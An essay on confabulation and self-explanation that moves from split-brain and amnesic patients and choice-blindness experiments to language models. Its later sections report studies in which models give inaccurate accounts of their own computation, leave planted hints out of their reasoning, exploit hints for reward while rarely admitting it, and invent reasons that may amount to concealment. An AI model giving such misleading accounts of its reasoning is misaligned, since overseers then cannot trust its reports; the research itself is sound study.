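All these theories are about false memories, whereas the interpreter is supposed to explain a person's own behaviour. A man who wrongly says that he worked with chickens is not explaining anything he has just done.

Patients who act on their invented memories may still be right about why they acted. Schnider's 58-year-old patient once left in the middle of a test because, she said, her children were out on the terrace and needed watching. No children were there, but if she believed they were, that belief made her leave and her explanation was correct. She would then resemble Sylvia, who really did choose the stockings because she thought they were brightest, whereas P.S. resembles Roberto, because the chicken shed had nothing to do with P.S.'s choice of the shovel.

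She would be a case of an interpreter at work only if she acted first and found the reason afterwards. She was active all day, so perhaps she acted out of restlessness and then thought of the children as a reason. The packed suitcase is harder to explain as restlessness, because packing takes a plan. The examiners could not tell whether the reason or the action came first, whereas in the shovel trial the experimenter had supplied the cause of the action and knew that the speaking hemisphere had not seen it.

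### Liking a man for forgotten reasons

In *Do alcoholic Korsakoff's syndrome patients acquire affective reactions?* (1985), Johnson, Kim and Risse showed Korsakoff patients photographs of two men with invented biographies. One man had done good things, such as saving a life, and the other had done bad things, such as abusing his wife. About 20 days later the patients remembered almost nothing of the biographies, but 78% preferred the good man. *The Role of Forgetting in Undermining Good Intentions* (Olson, Heberlein and colleagues, 2013) reports that the figure ranged from 78% to 89% across three tests, the earliest after two hours.

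The patients rated the two men less extremely than people with normal memories did, so losing the information had some effect on their ratings. In a companion experiment, the patients developed as strong a preference as other people for tunes they had heard five minutes earlier, although they were much worse at recognising them.

In this experiment, the experimenters know what caused the preference, and recall tests give independent evidence that the patient does not. This resembles the case of the split-brain patient who felt upset by something only her right hemisphere had seen. The comparison depends on how the patients explained their preference. The summary published with the 1985 paper reports preferences, ratings and recall but does not include their explanations, and neither does Olson and colleagues' description of the experiment.

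The answer would help to distinguish the three accounts. A patient who confidently said that the good man had a kinder face would be doing much the same as P.S., choosing a reason from what was in view. A patient who said "I don't know, I just like him" would show that people who can't recall the cause of a preference don't always invent one. To test the inference account, an experimenter could tell strangers which man a patient preferred, without giving them the biographies, and ask them to explain the preference. If they also mentioned his face, the patient could have given that reason without special access to their own mind.

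Similar preferences appear in people whose memory loss has other causes. The patient Boswell met people who played good, neutral or bad characters when they were with him. *Emotion-based learning* reports that he remembered none of them a week later. But when he had to pick the person he would like best from photographs, he chose the good one almost 80% of the time and almost never the bad one. In a much older case, the psychologist Édouard Claparède pricked a patient with a pin hidden in his hand when he greeted her. The next day she refused to shake his hand, though she did not remember the prick.

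These preferences come from what other people did, whereas a preference that came from the patient's own choice would be closer to self-explanation. When healthy people choose between two things they like about equally, they tend to rate the chosen one higher afterwards and the rejected one lower. *Do Amnesics Exhibit Cognitive Dissonance Reduction?* found an equally large shift in people with amnesia, which suggests that it doesn't depend on remembering the choice. Chammat, El Karoui and colleagues (2017) concluded the opposite in *Cognitive dissonance resolution depends on episodic memory*. If the result in amnesic patients is right, people's past choices can change what they like without their knowing it, and any reason they then give for liking it will leave the choice out.

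Healthy people's feelings can also outlast their memory of the facts behind them, and may even reverse. Olson and colleagues asked students to rate strangers about whom they had read one sentence. Straight after reading, the students slightly preferred unlucky people, such as a man stuck in a lift for three hours, to lucky ones, such as someone who had found money on the ground. Other volunteers rated them after a delay, when they had probably forgotten who was who, and preferred the lucky ones.

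## Healthy people explaining choices they did not make

The patients so far all had damaged or divided brains, but Gazzaniga holds that every healthy brain has an interpreter too and that the surgery only exposed it. If he is right, healthy people should also give confident false reasons when they don't know the true cause of what they did, but the inference account predicts the same mistakes.

### The adrenaline experiment

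Gazzaniga cites Stanley Schachter and Jerome Singer's 1962 experiment on healthy people. They secretly injected some volunteers with adrenaline and gave others a placebo. Each volunteer then spent time with an actor who behaved euphorically or angrily. In the usual account, the volunteers given adrenaline felt aroused without knowing why, and experienced the arousal as happiness or anger depending on the actor's behavior. If so, they resembled the split-brain patient who felt upset and blamed the experimenter.

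Barrett's *Schachter and Singer (1962)*, a note to her book on emotion, calls the experiment famous and controversial. Replication Index's *Schachter and Singer 1962 the experiment that never happened* (2019), a critical blog post, explains why. Later in 1962, Schachter and Ladd Wheeler admitted that the differences between adrenaline and placebo were "significant, at best, at borderline levels". They then tried again, with a film meant to amuse people. People given adrenaline seemed slightly more amused than those given a placebo, but the difference was not statistically significant.

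Other researchers' results are mixed. Manstead (1979), in *A role-playing replication of Schachter and Singer's (1962) study*, questioned assumptions behind the original procedure. *Construct Accessibility and the Misattribution of Arousal* (1994) reports results consistent with the original in people who were still aroused some time after exercising and had no obvious explanation for it. The idea may be partly true, but the 1962 experiment is too weak to show that healthy people have an interpreter.

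### Four identical pairs of stockings

Nisbett and Wilson (1977) argued more broadly in *Telling More Than We Can Know* that people have little or no direct access to the processes behind their judgements and choices. In one experiment, they laid out four identical pairs of nylon stockings and asked 52 passers-by which was the best quality, and why. Bortolotti adapted this experiment for Sylvia and Roberto.

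People chose the rightmost pair of stockings almost four times as often as the leftmost, but nobody mentioned its position as a reason. When asked whether position could have mattered, virtually everyone denied it, usually with a worried glance at the interviewer. Nisbett and Wilson suggest that knit, sheerness and weave seem like plausible reasons for liking stockings, while their place on a table does not.

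It is less certain that position caused the choices. A commentary on Newell and Shanks (2014), *Unconscious influences on decision making*, points out that shoppers may have worked from left to right, preferring each new pair if it was as good as the last. They would then have ended up with the rightmost pair without being attracted by its position, and their denials would be correct. Any claim that the chosen pair had a finer weave would still be false, but the interviewer had practically forced people to find a difference by asking which of four identical pairs was best.

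*Telling Just What We Know* (2025) objects that the experiment tests whether people know what caused their decision, not whether they can observe themselves deciding. A shopper might accurately describe comparing the pairs one by one and still not know why they chose the last pair.

An older experiment by Norman Maier, which Nisbett and Wilson also describe, is harder to dismiss. Maier hung two cords from a ceiling, too far apart for anyone to reach both, and asked people to tie them together. One solution was to tie a weight to a cord and swing it. When people got stuck, Maier casually set one cord in motion, and they typically found the solution within 45 seconds. Fewer than a third mentioned this hint, even when he kept asking how they had found the solution. Some people had also seen him twirl a weight on a cord, which he had shown did not help. All of these people said that the twirling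 had helped them and the moving cord had not.

### What an outsider would have guessed

Nisbett and Wilson argued that people answer questions about their reasons by judging what would plausibly cause such behaviour. A man asked why he enjoyed a party might say he liked the people there. On their account, he has asked himself why people enjoy parties and perhaps quickly checked that his worst enemies were absent. An observer could reach the same answer by the same reasoning, but without that check.

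Nisbett and Nancy Bellows tested this by asking women to read a job applicant's file and rate her on four qualities. The experimenters varied five details, such as whether she was attractive and whether she had spilled coffee over the interviewer's desk. They measured each detail's actual effect by comparing ratings from women who had and had not read it. The women also said how much each detail had influenced them. Observers who had not seen the file guessed how much such details would influence them.

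The table gives the correlations between these answers, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no relationship.

| Quality rated | Women's reports and observers' guesses | Women's reports and true effects |
|---|---|---|
| Likeable | 0.89 | −0.31 |
| Sympathetic | 0.84 | 0.14 |
| Intelligent | 0.99 | 0.94 |
| Flexible | 0.77 | 0.11 |

The women were right only about intelligence, probably because everyone knows which details ought to affect that judgement. The observers were just as accurate, with a correlation of 0.98. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that an accurate report shows self-knowledge only if it is more accurate than an observer's guess, a requirement close to the definition of privileged access.

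These figures are less decisive than they look, because each correlation compares averages for only five details, and averaging hides what individuals know about themselves. If the coffee made some women like the applicant more and others less, every woman could correctly report its effect on her even though the average effect was near zero. Critics who objected to the experiment's statistical tests soon reanalysed it and found clear evidence that the women had some access to what had influenced them.

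The women also couldn't observe the effect the experimenters were measuring. Ericsson and Simon (1980) note in *Verbal Reports as Data* that someone who has read only one version of a file can't remember how she would have reacted to another. She has to infer it, as the observers did.

Another of Nisbett and Wilson's experiments has a similar problem with group results. Students memorised word pairs such as "ocean" and "moon", which made them more likely to answer "Tide" when asked to name a detergent. Across eight cues, the share of students who gave the expected word rose from 10% to 20%. When explaining their answers, students almost never mentioned the word pairs and gave reasons such as "My mother uses Tide". But about half of those who gave an expected word would have done so anyway, so any one student's stated reason may have been the true one.

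### Reasons for the wrong photograph

Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and their colleagues at Lund University used a card trick to catch individuals giving a false reason (*Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, 2005). They showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked them to point to the more attractive face in each pair. The experimenter then laid the photographs face down, slid the chosen one across the table and sometimes asked the participant to explain the choice.

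Each participant saw 15 pairs, and in three of them the experimenter switched the faces. He had hidden a card showing the other face behind each photograph. He slid the hidden card across and covered the original with his sleeve. The participant picked up the face they had just rejected and explained why they preferred it.

Participants noticed only 46 of 354 switches at the time, or 13%. The total was no more than 26% even after including those who said afterwards that they had noticed something. Participants were no better at spotting the switch when the faces looked less alike, but they did better when they had unlimited time to choose. Johansson's team called the effect *choice blindness*. Johansson told the British Psychological Society's Digest that interviews after the experiment ruled out participants having noticed but being afraid to say so.

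In *Magic at the Marketplace*, Hall and colleagues (2010) found much the same with jam and tea. Participants chose between two samples, then explained their choice while tasting or smelling it again, unaware that the experimenters had switched the contents. Participants detected no more than a third of the switches, and no more than half even when the jams were cinnamon-apple and bitter grapefruit. Researchers have since tried a related trick on language models, making a model appear to have produced a word that it did not.

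Three raters scored the explanations for emotion, detail and certainty without knowing which ones followed a switch, and found no difference between explanations of real and switched choices. Some participants praised a feature that only the face in their hand had, like someone who picked a blonde woman and then said they chose her for her dark hair. Others gave a reason that fitted only their original choice, such as a smile, while holding a photograph of a solemn face. So the original choice sometimes affected the explanation even when the participant did not notice the switch.

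In *How something can be said about telling more than we can know* (2006), Johansson, Hall and colleagues repeated the experiment with 80 people, who detected 27.5% of the switches. This time they encouraged some participants to talk for up to a minute. They used a computer to compare the wording of 228 explanations of real choices with that of 163 explanations of switched ones, and again found few differences.

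Johansson's team mention a radical reading, that even explanations of real choices are usually confabulated. The similarity between those explanations and the ones people gave for choices they hadn't made doesn't establish this. The explanations in the first experiment were often only a few words long, and people praise eyes and hair whichever photo they are holding, so true and false reasons could easily sound alike.

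Choice blindness also involves a different mistake from the shovel trial. P.S. was right that his hand had chosen the shovel but wrong about why, whereas these participants were wrong about which photograph they had chosen. What they said in favour of the photograph therefore could not explain their choice, though it may have accurately described what they liked about it.

### Asking sooner and asking differently

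Ericsson and Simon accepted Nisbett and Wilson's findings but attributed the inaccurate reports to the questions people were asked. On their model, people can report whatever they are attending to, and can remember it for a short while afterwards. Their reports become unreliable if the experimenter asks too late, or asks about something they never attended to, because they then infer an answer.

One of their examples is a boy who played a wheel of fortune game in which patterns signalled whether he would win. He had learned to predict the outcome correctly. When the experimenters asked how the winning and losing patterns differed, he said he didn't know, and when they pressed him, he gave a wrong description. He had noticed that he didn't know the answer and seems to have invented one only because they insisted.

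They also point to studies in which reports and behaviour agreed. In a study by Schwartz, people sorted cards and gave a reason for each placement, and all but 2 of the 1,962 reasons were consistent with where they had put the card. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because a reason invented to fit the action would also be consistent with it, as the chicken-shed explanation was with choosing the shovel. Reports made before the action are more convincing. In an experiment by Dulany and O'Connell, people stated their rule before placing each card, and departed from it on only 11 of 34,408 trials.

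Timing can't be the whole problem in choice blindness, because the experimenter asked for reasons within seconds, but the way he asked may have mattered. Petitmengin, Remillieux and colleagues (2013), in *A gap in Nisbett and Wilson's findings?*, repeated the experiment with 30 students. For one of the three switched pairs, the interviewer handed over the photograph face down and spent 17 to 45 minutes helping the student relive the moment of choosing. She asked questions such as what they had looked at first, but never why they had made the choice. The student turned the photograph over only after this interview.

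| | After the long interview | After the usual question |
|---|---|---|
| Noticed on seeing the photograph | 8 of 25 | 5 of 48 |
| Noticed at any stage | 20 of 25 | 16 of 48 |

The students detected the switch far more often, even though the longer delay should have made their memories worse. Petitmengin and colleagues conclude that people normally have a usable memory of their choice but don't consult it. When an experimenter they trust shows them a photograph and asks why they chose it, they justify choosing whichever photograph they are shown.

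The interviewer knew which photographs had been switched and might have given hints. Petitmengin and colleagues reply that she never suggested what the faces looked like, and that others can check the recordings. No student had an equally long conversation about something else, so it isn't clear how much of the improvement came from this particular method. Seventeen of the 25 students still gave no clear sign of noticing when they turned the photograph over, and more than half of the detections after the long interview came only when the researchers questioned the students at the end.

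The result shows that people can remember which face they chose. Petitmengin and colleagues also say that the students' descriptions of how they chose are reliable. But a student may remember a face perfectly and still be wrong about what drew them to it.

### Whether everyone has an interpreter

Healthy people give false reasons of the same kind as P.S.'s, so a cut connection between the hemispheres is not necessary to produce them. Maier's volunteers had seen the hint, and most of Petitmengin's students could recover the memory that contradicted the photograph. The surgery let Gazzaniga be unusually sure that the speaker had no access to the true cause, whereas healthy people can ignore a cause they have seen.

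Gazzaniga expected everyone to invent explanations, so these findings fit his theory. They also fit the inference account, which predicts that observers will give the same reasons as participants, as Nisbett and Wilson's observers largely did. A dedicated interpreter that used the same evidence as an observer might also give the same reasons, so these experiments can't rule one out. But the results don't require one, since the same beliefs about why people like parties, stockings or job applicants can explain both one's own behaviour and a stranger's. The evidence that would favour a separate system would come from a person who has lost only the ability to explain their own actions, and studies of healthy volunteers can't provide it.

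Choice blindness also gives some support to the failed-checking account. Participants had a memory that could have exposed the switch, but most did not check the photograph against it until prompted. They had no brain damage, so this failure differs from the one Hirstein describes in patients. People may not bother to check a claim that nobody has given them reason to doubt. Carelessness is unlikely to be the whole explanation, though, because *Choice blindness in financial decision making* reports that many people miss such switches even when researchers account for attention, engagement and social pressure.

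The philosopher Peter Carruthers takes the inference account further than Nisbett and Wilson, who thought that people know their own emotions, evaluations and plans better than an observer does, and lack access only to the processes that produce them. In *Knowledge of our own thoughts is just as interpretive* (National Humanities Center, 2011), a short statement of his theory, Carruthers argues that people have to interpret even their own thoughts, as they interpret other people's, but with extra evidence such as their inner speech and mental images. On his view, someone who silently says "I'll take the one on the left" hears the words and infers a decision from them.

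Many philosophers disagree, including Alvin Goldman, Shaun Nichols and Stephen Stich, who think that people can know at least some of their own attitudes without interpretation. Other critics use studies of autism, and of logical reasoning under a mental load, to argue that some attitudes are conscious in their own right. The experiments above do not settle the dispute because they mostly concern the causes of choices, and someone could be wrong about why she prefers a face while knowing directly that she prefers it.

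Choice blindness comes closer, because it seems to show people mistaken about the preference itself. But they had been handed the wrong photograph, and a person with direct knowledge of a preference might still trust the photograph over a fading memory. Comparing people with observers can't easily refute Carruthers either. If people did explain themselves better than observers, he could attribute the difference to their inner speech, so a fair test would need an observer who had heard that speech too.

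## A language model describing how it added two numbers

In the shovel trial, the experimenters knew why P.S.'s left hand had moved because they had shown his right hemisphere the snow. Researchers can also look for the cause of a language model's answer inside the model, because they can record every number it computes. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues did this with Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model that Anthropic released in October 2024. They asked it for 36 + 59 in one word, and it answered 95. When they asked how it had got that, it replied that it had added the ones (6 + 9 = 15), carried the 1, and then added the tens (3 + 5 + 1 = 9).

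Schools teach this method, but the computation that the researchers traced looks quite different.

### Two paths to 95

A model's activations are hard to interpret because each neuron usually responds to several unrelated things. The team therefore trained a second network to imitate much of the model, using 30 million units, called features, that are easier to interpret. Each feature tends to respond to one recognisable thing, such as a number ending in 9. For a given question, the team can work backwards from the answer and draw a graph of the active features and their effects on each other.

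The graph for 36 + 59 has two paths that run side by side:

| | Rough size | Last digit |
|---|---|---|
| Taken from the question | One number is near 36 and the other near 60 | One number ends in 6 and the other in 9 |
| Looked up | Something near 36 plus something near 60 | Something ending in 6 plus something ending in 9 |
| Result | The sum is near 92 | The sum ends in 5 |

The last-digit path establishes exactly that the answer ends in 5, but not whether it is 5, 95 or 195. The rough path narrows it to somewhere around the low nineties, and only 95 fits both. The graph has no step that carries a 1 because the rough path estimates the whole sum, including the ones digits, and only has to come within five of the right answer.

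The researchers then tested this account by changing activations in the original model. The feature for adding a 6 to a 9 was also active when the model completed a reference to an article in volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The model predicted the year 1995, which is 1959 plus 36. When the researchers swapped in the features for 9 plus 9, it predicted 1998. In the original sum, suppressing the features for "ends in 6" changed the answer to 98, as if the model had added 9 to 9 and kept the rough size. Suppressing the features for "ends in 9" gave 91, although 6 plus 6 would suggest 92.

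### What the tracing can't show

Lindsey and colleagues say that their method gives satisfying insight into about a quarter of the questions they try, and that they chose their published examples from these successes. The second network imitates the first imperfectly, so the graphs include "error" terms that nobody can interpret. The method also takes the model's attention as given, so it can't explain why the model used one earlier token rather than another. The experiments with changed activations are good evidence that the two paths affect the answer, but they can't rule out a carrying step that is missing from the graph.

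The team traced how the model produced the 95, but not how it produced the explanation, which is a more serious limit for the question of self-explanation. They recomputed the graph within the longer conversation and found the same features behind the answer, but this doesn't show what produced the words "carried the 1". The activations from the sum were still available when the model wrote its explanation, and the graph can't show whether the model used them.

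### How wrong the explanation was

Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, treat the reply as incomplete because it leaves out the lookup-table shortcuts, and they describe explanations with this fault as "lossy, not false". This is partly right, because the model has memorised the sums of one-digit numbers, and 6 + 9 did help to produce the answer. But the reply also lists carrying a 1 and adding 3 + 5 + 1, and the graph contains neither step. Unless the tracing missed them, that part of the reply is false.

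The wording of the question may have been partly responsible. "How did you get that?" can be a request for a report, but teachers also ask it when they want a pupil to justify an answer. The reply is an excellent justification, because anyone who follows the steps will reach 95 and see why it is right. If the model was justifying its answer, the mistake would be to read the reply as a description of what happened inside the model.

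The accuracy of the school account also depends on the model. In *Modular Arithmetic*, Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues (2025) found that several open models, including versions of Llama 3, OLMo 2 and Gemma 2, have largely separate groups of neurons for the units, tens and hundreds. In one example, a model was adding 347 and 231, which makes 578. When the team replaced the activations of its units group with those from 261 + 512, which makes 773, the model answered 573. In addition problems, swapping the units group produced exactly the intended answer 51% of the time in the smaller of two Llama 3 models and 24% of the time in the larger, so the separation is far from complete.

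Adding digit by digit is closer to the school method than Haiku's rough estimate is, although the groups work in parallel, not from right to left. Baeumel and colleagues also used sums without carrying, the step Haiku claimed to have performed, in their main experiments. If one of these models said it had added the ones and then the tens, it would be more accurate than Haiku was, while using much the same words.

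### Repeating a method and reporting one's own

This makes it hard to treat such a sentence as self-knowledge. A model *reports* its own method if its account depends on how it reached the answer. If it would have given the same account whatever it had done, it is merely *repeating* a method, though the account may still happen to be true.

Haiku's reply appears to repeat the kind of explanation found in its training text. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learned to explain addition by imitating such explanations, but learned to add through the gradual adjustment of its internal connections. Nothing obvious in the training would have made its explanations match its method.

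P.S. based his story about the chicken shed on the claw he had seen and the sight of his own hand on the shovel. He would have needed a different story if his hand had gone to another card. The model's reply needs only the two numbers and their sum, and anyone who has been to school could have written it without knowing that a machine had done the addition. Unlike Gazzaniga's interpreter, the model may not have used any information about its own act. It is closer to Nisbett and Wilson's shoppers, who seem to have explained their choices with common ideas about what makes stockings good.

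Checking whether explanations are correct won't distinguish the two possibilities. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) makes the general point that accurate behaviour alone often can't establish introspection, and calls for evidence that the state and the report share a causal process. For addition, researchers could change how a model reaches 95 while keeping the answer the same, and see whether its account changes too.

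The school method can be a fair description when a model writes out its working before it answers. Dalton (2026), in *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, studied addition in Olmo-3, an open model with published versions from successive stages of training. Dalton could read the carries from the model's activations, but altering them did not reliably alter the answer. In 64 pairs of problems, replacing activations to flip one carry never produced the answer that the flipped carry should give. A more elaborate technique succeeded in at most 12.5% of cases. The written working had more effect on the model's output. In the fully trained version, blocking attention to lines about carrying changed later predictions more than blocking attention to random lines did.

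A model that writes "carry the 1" before giving its answer has probably used that line, and can describe its method by rereading the text. An observer could do the same. Haiku had to answer in one word, so it had no such text to reread.

Models sometimes explain their own behaviour more accurately when there is no standard account to repeat. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) summarises a study in which models made choices and then reported how heavily they had weighted each attribute of the options. The reported weights correlated with the weights that drove the choices at 0.54 and 0.50. After training on examples of accurate self-report, the correlations rose to 0.74 and 0.75 in subject areas that the training had not covered. Addition may be an unusually hard test because it has a standard explanation that will satisfy almost anyone who asks.

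### Knowing the rule and getting the answer wrong

Zhang (2025), in *Comprehension Without Competence*, describes a different mismatch and calls it "computational split-brain syndrome". Claude Sonnet 4, a later Anthropic model, answered that 9.11 is greater than 9.9 by 0.21, when 9.9 is actually greater by 0.79. OpenAI's GPT-4o made the same mistake and mentioned software versions, where 9.11 does come after 9.9. Yet both models could explain the correct method, which is to line up the decimal points and compare the digits from left to right. Claude Sonnet 4 also worked through the same pair correctly as a teaching example.

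| | What was done | What was said |
|---|---|---|
| P.S. | The left hand chose a card that matched the snow | A false reason for choosing it |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | A correct sum | A method that the tracing did not find |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | A wrong comparison | The correct rule for comparing decimals |

Claude Sonnet 4 was explaining how to compare decimals in general, not how it had just compared these two, so its explanation was not a false account of what it had done. Zhang likens the models to patients who can describe actions that they can't perform. P.S. had the opposite problem, so the name "split-brain" would suit the addition example better than this one.

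The two examples do not form a double dissociation, even though Haiku performed well and explained badly while Claude Sonnet 4 did the reverse. A double dissociation has to involve the same two abilities both times. Claude Sonnet 4 succeeded in stating a general rule, which Haiku could also do, but what Haiku failed to do was describe its own method. A model would show both faults if it got the comparison wrong and then, when asked how it had reached its answer, said it had lined up the decimal points.

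*Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) names this kind of gap after the fake villages that a Russian minister supposedly built to impress Catherine the Great. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding*, by Queloz and Beckmann (2026), describes how GPT-4o correctly explained that the first and third lines must rhyme in an ABAB rhyme scheme, then completed a poem by pairing "out" with "soft". When asked, it said that these words don't rhyme. Queloz and Beckmann think such a model has some understanding, but that its mechanisms for explaining, performing and spotting errors are poorly integrated. They interpret Haiku's addition the same way.

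### Whether the architecture is to blame

Zhang argues that the gap comes from the way language models work, so more training, larger models or better prompts will not close it.

- *Representation.* A model learns its starting representation of each token from every context in which the token appears, so numbers keep irrelevant associations. Llama 2, an older open model, continued "9.11 is a" with words such as "day" and "tragedy", and "9.9 is a" with words such as "number" and "decimal". Its representation of 10 was also closer to that of 1 than to that of 9.
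- *Computation.* Attention can only blend information that is already there, so another part of each layer, the feed-forward network, has to produce the result of a calculation. Zhang argues that training leads these networks to store patterns instead of learning exact procedures. As evidence, Zhang reports that Llama 2's activations during arithmetic approached their final form gradually over the layers.
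- *Instruction and execution.* Training a model to predict the next token treats a description of a procedure and a worked example as two pieces of text, and gives the model no mechanism for using one to guide the other. Zhang took 250 arithmetic problems, wrote each as an instruction, an equation and a word problem, and found that Llama 2 represented the instructions separately from the other two.

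The last finding is weak evidence for a disconnection. Any good predictor of text would represent an instruction about multiplying and a finished equation differently, because they use different words and lead to different continuations. Separate representations can also still influence each other. The gradual approach to an answer is no stronger evidence, because a genuine procedure spread over many layers would look much the same.

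Other findings count against the idea that models only store patterns. The model that answered 573 had combined parts of two sums, and 573 was the answer to neither, so it can't have come from a memory of either whole sum. Haiku's feature for adding 6 and 9 was active in astronomical tables, lists of costs and journal references as well as in plain sums, which suggests that irrelevant associations need not stop a model from reusing a calculation across subjects. Multiplying whole numbers is a standard example of a problem in TC⁰, a class that computer scientists use to describe what a model with a fixed number of layers can compute, so Zhang is wrong to claim that multiplication lies outside it. Comparing 9.9 with 9.11 doesn't require multiplication anyway.

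Zhang's own example may be the best evidence against an architectural limit. Claude Sonnet 4 got the comparison right when it was teaching but wrong when it was answering, though its architecture was the same. Zhang accepts that writing out intermediate steps lets a model solve problems it could not solve at once, but regards this as a workaround and restricts the argument to models without tools or written reasoning. This restriction matters a great deal in late 2026, because the strongest models routinely use both.

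Queloz and Beckmann list several reasons why a model with a sound mechanism for a task might still make a mistake. The mechanism may not switch on, it may apply to the wrong thing, other mechanisms may outweigh it, or the model may not have enough computation to use it before answering. In one study they cite, models failed to balance brackets because unreliable mechanisms outweighed reliable ones. Strengthening the reliable ones raised accuracy from about zero to nearly 100%. The mistake about 9.11 could have a similar cause, with associations from dates and software versions outweighing a sound comparison. If so, suppressing those associations should correct the answer, which would be impossible if the architecture prevented a correct comparison.

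Recent models can still know a rule but fail to follow it. *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (2026) describes a case in which Claude 4.7 Opus understood that a text had to have a palindromic structure. It drafted, counted and revised the text, but was still one word out in two of three pairs. *ICLWorld* (2026) tests whether AI agents can apply a newly learned rule to tasks on a computer or with a robot. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra identified the rule correctly at least 97% of the time before acting, but succeeded in only 57.7% of the matching computer runs and 19.6% of the robot runs.

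Many of these failures may be unrelated to a split between instruction and execution, since a person can also know exactly what a robot arm should do and be clumsy at controlling it. The same benchmark tests Zhang's claim that a stated rule can't guide execution. Without the rule, the agents succeeded on at most 8.1% of the computer tasks and none of the robot tasks. The rule made a large difference to what they did, even though they often carried it out badly.

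## Language models that leave out a planted cause of their answer

Researchers had to work backwards from Claude 3.5 Haiku's answer to learn how it added 36 and 59. They can be surer of a cause they supplied themselves, as in the shovel trial. With language models, the planted cause is usually a hint in the question. Researchers can check whether the hint affected the answer by asking the same question without it.

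Miles Turpin and colleagues introduced this approach in 2023. They gave models worked multiple-choice examples in which the correct answer was always in the same position, such as B. Barez and colleagues report that GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 then often chose that position on new questions, and their accuracy fell by as much as 36%. The models' reasoning supported whichever option they had chosen and never mentioned the pattern, much as Nisbett and Wilson's shoppers never mentioned position.

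The models Turpin tested wrote their reasoning before answering. Other researchers ask for an explanation after the model answers, which is closer to asking P.S. why he pointed to the shovel.

### Reasoning written before the answer

In 2025 Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested reasoning models, which are trained to write a long chain of thought before they answer, by adding hints to exam questions. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in 25% of cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. Young (2026) summarises these results in *Lie to Me* and adds that the reasoning tended to be longer when it omitted the hint, so a lack of space doesn't explain the omissions. When further training led models to exploit hints to earn a higher reward, they mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

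Young then tested six kinds of hint on 12 models that anyone can download. Each model answered 498 questions without a hint and again with each hint, which always pointed to a wrong option. In 10,276 cases the model switched to that option. Depending on the model, the reasoning acknowledged the hint between 39.7% and 89.9% of the time. Models acknowledged 79% of the hints that supposedly came from unauthorised access to the answer key, 54% of those attributed to a Stanford professor, and 36% of those in which the model was told it had given the same answer before.

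These percentages depend heavily on the test. DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged the hint 39% of the time in Anthropic's study and 75% in Young's, which used blunter hints and a broader definition of acknowledgement. *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (Chua and Evans, 2025) reported 59%. On the same 10,276 cases, one of Young's automated judges counted 69.7% as acknowledging the hint and another counted 82.6%. Comparisons within a single study are more informative. Chua and Evans found that DeepSeek's non-reasoning model described the hint's influence only 7% of the time, compared with R1's 59%.

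Young also compared the reasoning with the final text shown to the user. A keyword search found the hint in the reasoning about 87.5% of the time, but in the final text only 28.6% of the time. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and zero. Young calls this suppression, but the questions asked only for one option, so a short reply with no reasons would be normal. Either way, the omissions were not due to a missing record, because the hint was in the reasoning the models had just written.

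In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) planted the cause inside the network instead. They gave five small models questions with two possible answers. The activations just before the reasoning began often predicted the final answer, so the team calculated the average difference in these activations between runs that ended in "yes" and runs that ended in "no". Adding this difference to the activations while the model wrote often reversed its answer, and did so more often than adding a random change of the same size.

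In one example, a model had reasoned correctly about a sports question, but after Cox and colleagues altered its activations, it wrote that Lionel Messi is a basketball player, which supported its new, wrong answer. In other cases the reasoning stayed true but the answer no longer followed from it. Cox and colleagues call the false statements confabulation. But they altered the activations at every word, so the change may have produced the claim about Messi directly, rather than leading the model to invent it to justify an answer already chosen. The method also reversed few answers in a reasoning model.

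### Explanations given after the answer

Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, planted a cause in a model's own reasoning and then asked the model to explain itself. They gave three reasoning models requests such as "List the five greatest scientists of the 20th century", which almost always produced a list that included Einstein. They then inserted a sentence into the reasoning, worded as the model's own thought, that it should avoid Einstein, either because it hated humans or because pseudo-scientific groups had misused his name. Across 50 such requests, the expected item appeared in over 99% of lists before the insertion and in 7% to 44% after it, depending on the model and the reason.

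When the team asked why the item was missing, the models gave the hatred of humans as the reason in only 1.0% to 17.9% of cases, and the milder reason in 14.2% to 70.9%. Otherwise they tended to invent a reason, such as wanting to cover a diversity of fields. These rates may be too low. In one passage, the team describes asking the question only when the item was missing, but in another, after all 30,000 altered runs. If the second description is right, some models had to explain an omission that never happened.

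One model wrote that its private reasoning had contained an "emotionally charged instruction" to avoid Einstein, so the planted sentence was still available to it. The models also disclosed the respectable reason more often than the shameful one, which looks more like concealment than ignorance. If they were concealing the reason, their explanations were closer to lies than to confabulations. Hao and colleagues report that activation patterns associated with deception were strong while the models were inventing explanations. But this is only a correlation, and the offensive content might have caused the patterns.

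### An expert who is always wrong

Eftekharizadeh planted a more neutral cause and examined the explanations more thoroughly. Each of 2,116 multiple-choice questions began with the sentence "A domain expert reviewing this question concluded that the answer is (X)", where X was always a wrong option. Eftekharizadeh measured the sentence's effect as the difference between how often a model chose X with it and without it. The comparison matters because three of the models chose X about 22% of the time even without the sentence.

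The next prompt contained the question, X as the model's answer, and the words "Why did you choose (X)? Because", which the model continued for up to 48 tokens.

| Model | Rise in choosing the expert's option | Explanations that credited the expert |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 68.3 percentage points | 1.75% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 63.8 percentage points | 0.43% |
| Qwen3-8B | 65.0 percentage points | 6.43% |
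| Llama-3.2-1B | 29.7 percentage points | 1.37% |

The numbers in the names give each model's approximate size in billions of parameters, the adjustable values set by training.

Keyword searches can miss paraphrases, so Eftekharizadeh read every explanation that the search had flagged and used much broader searches on the rest. Among 8,464 explanations, this found only eight mentions that the first search had missed. In seven of those, the explanation reached the 48-token limit just before the word for the expert. The limit could also have cut off other explanations before they mentioned the expert, and no search could detect those cases.

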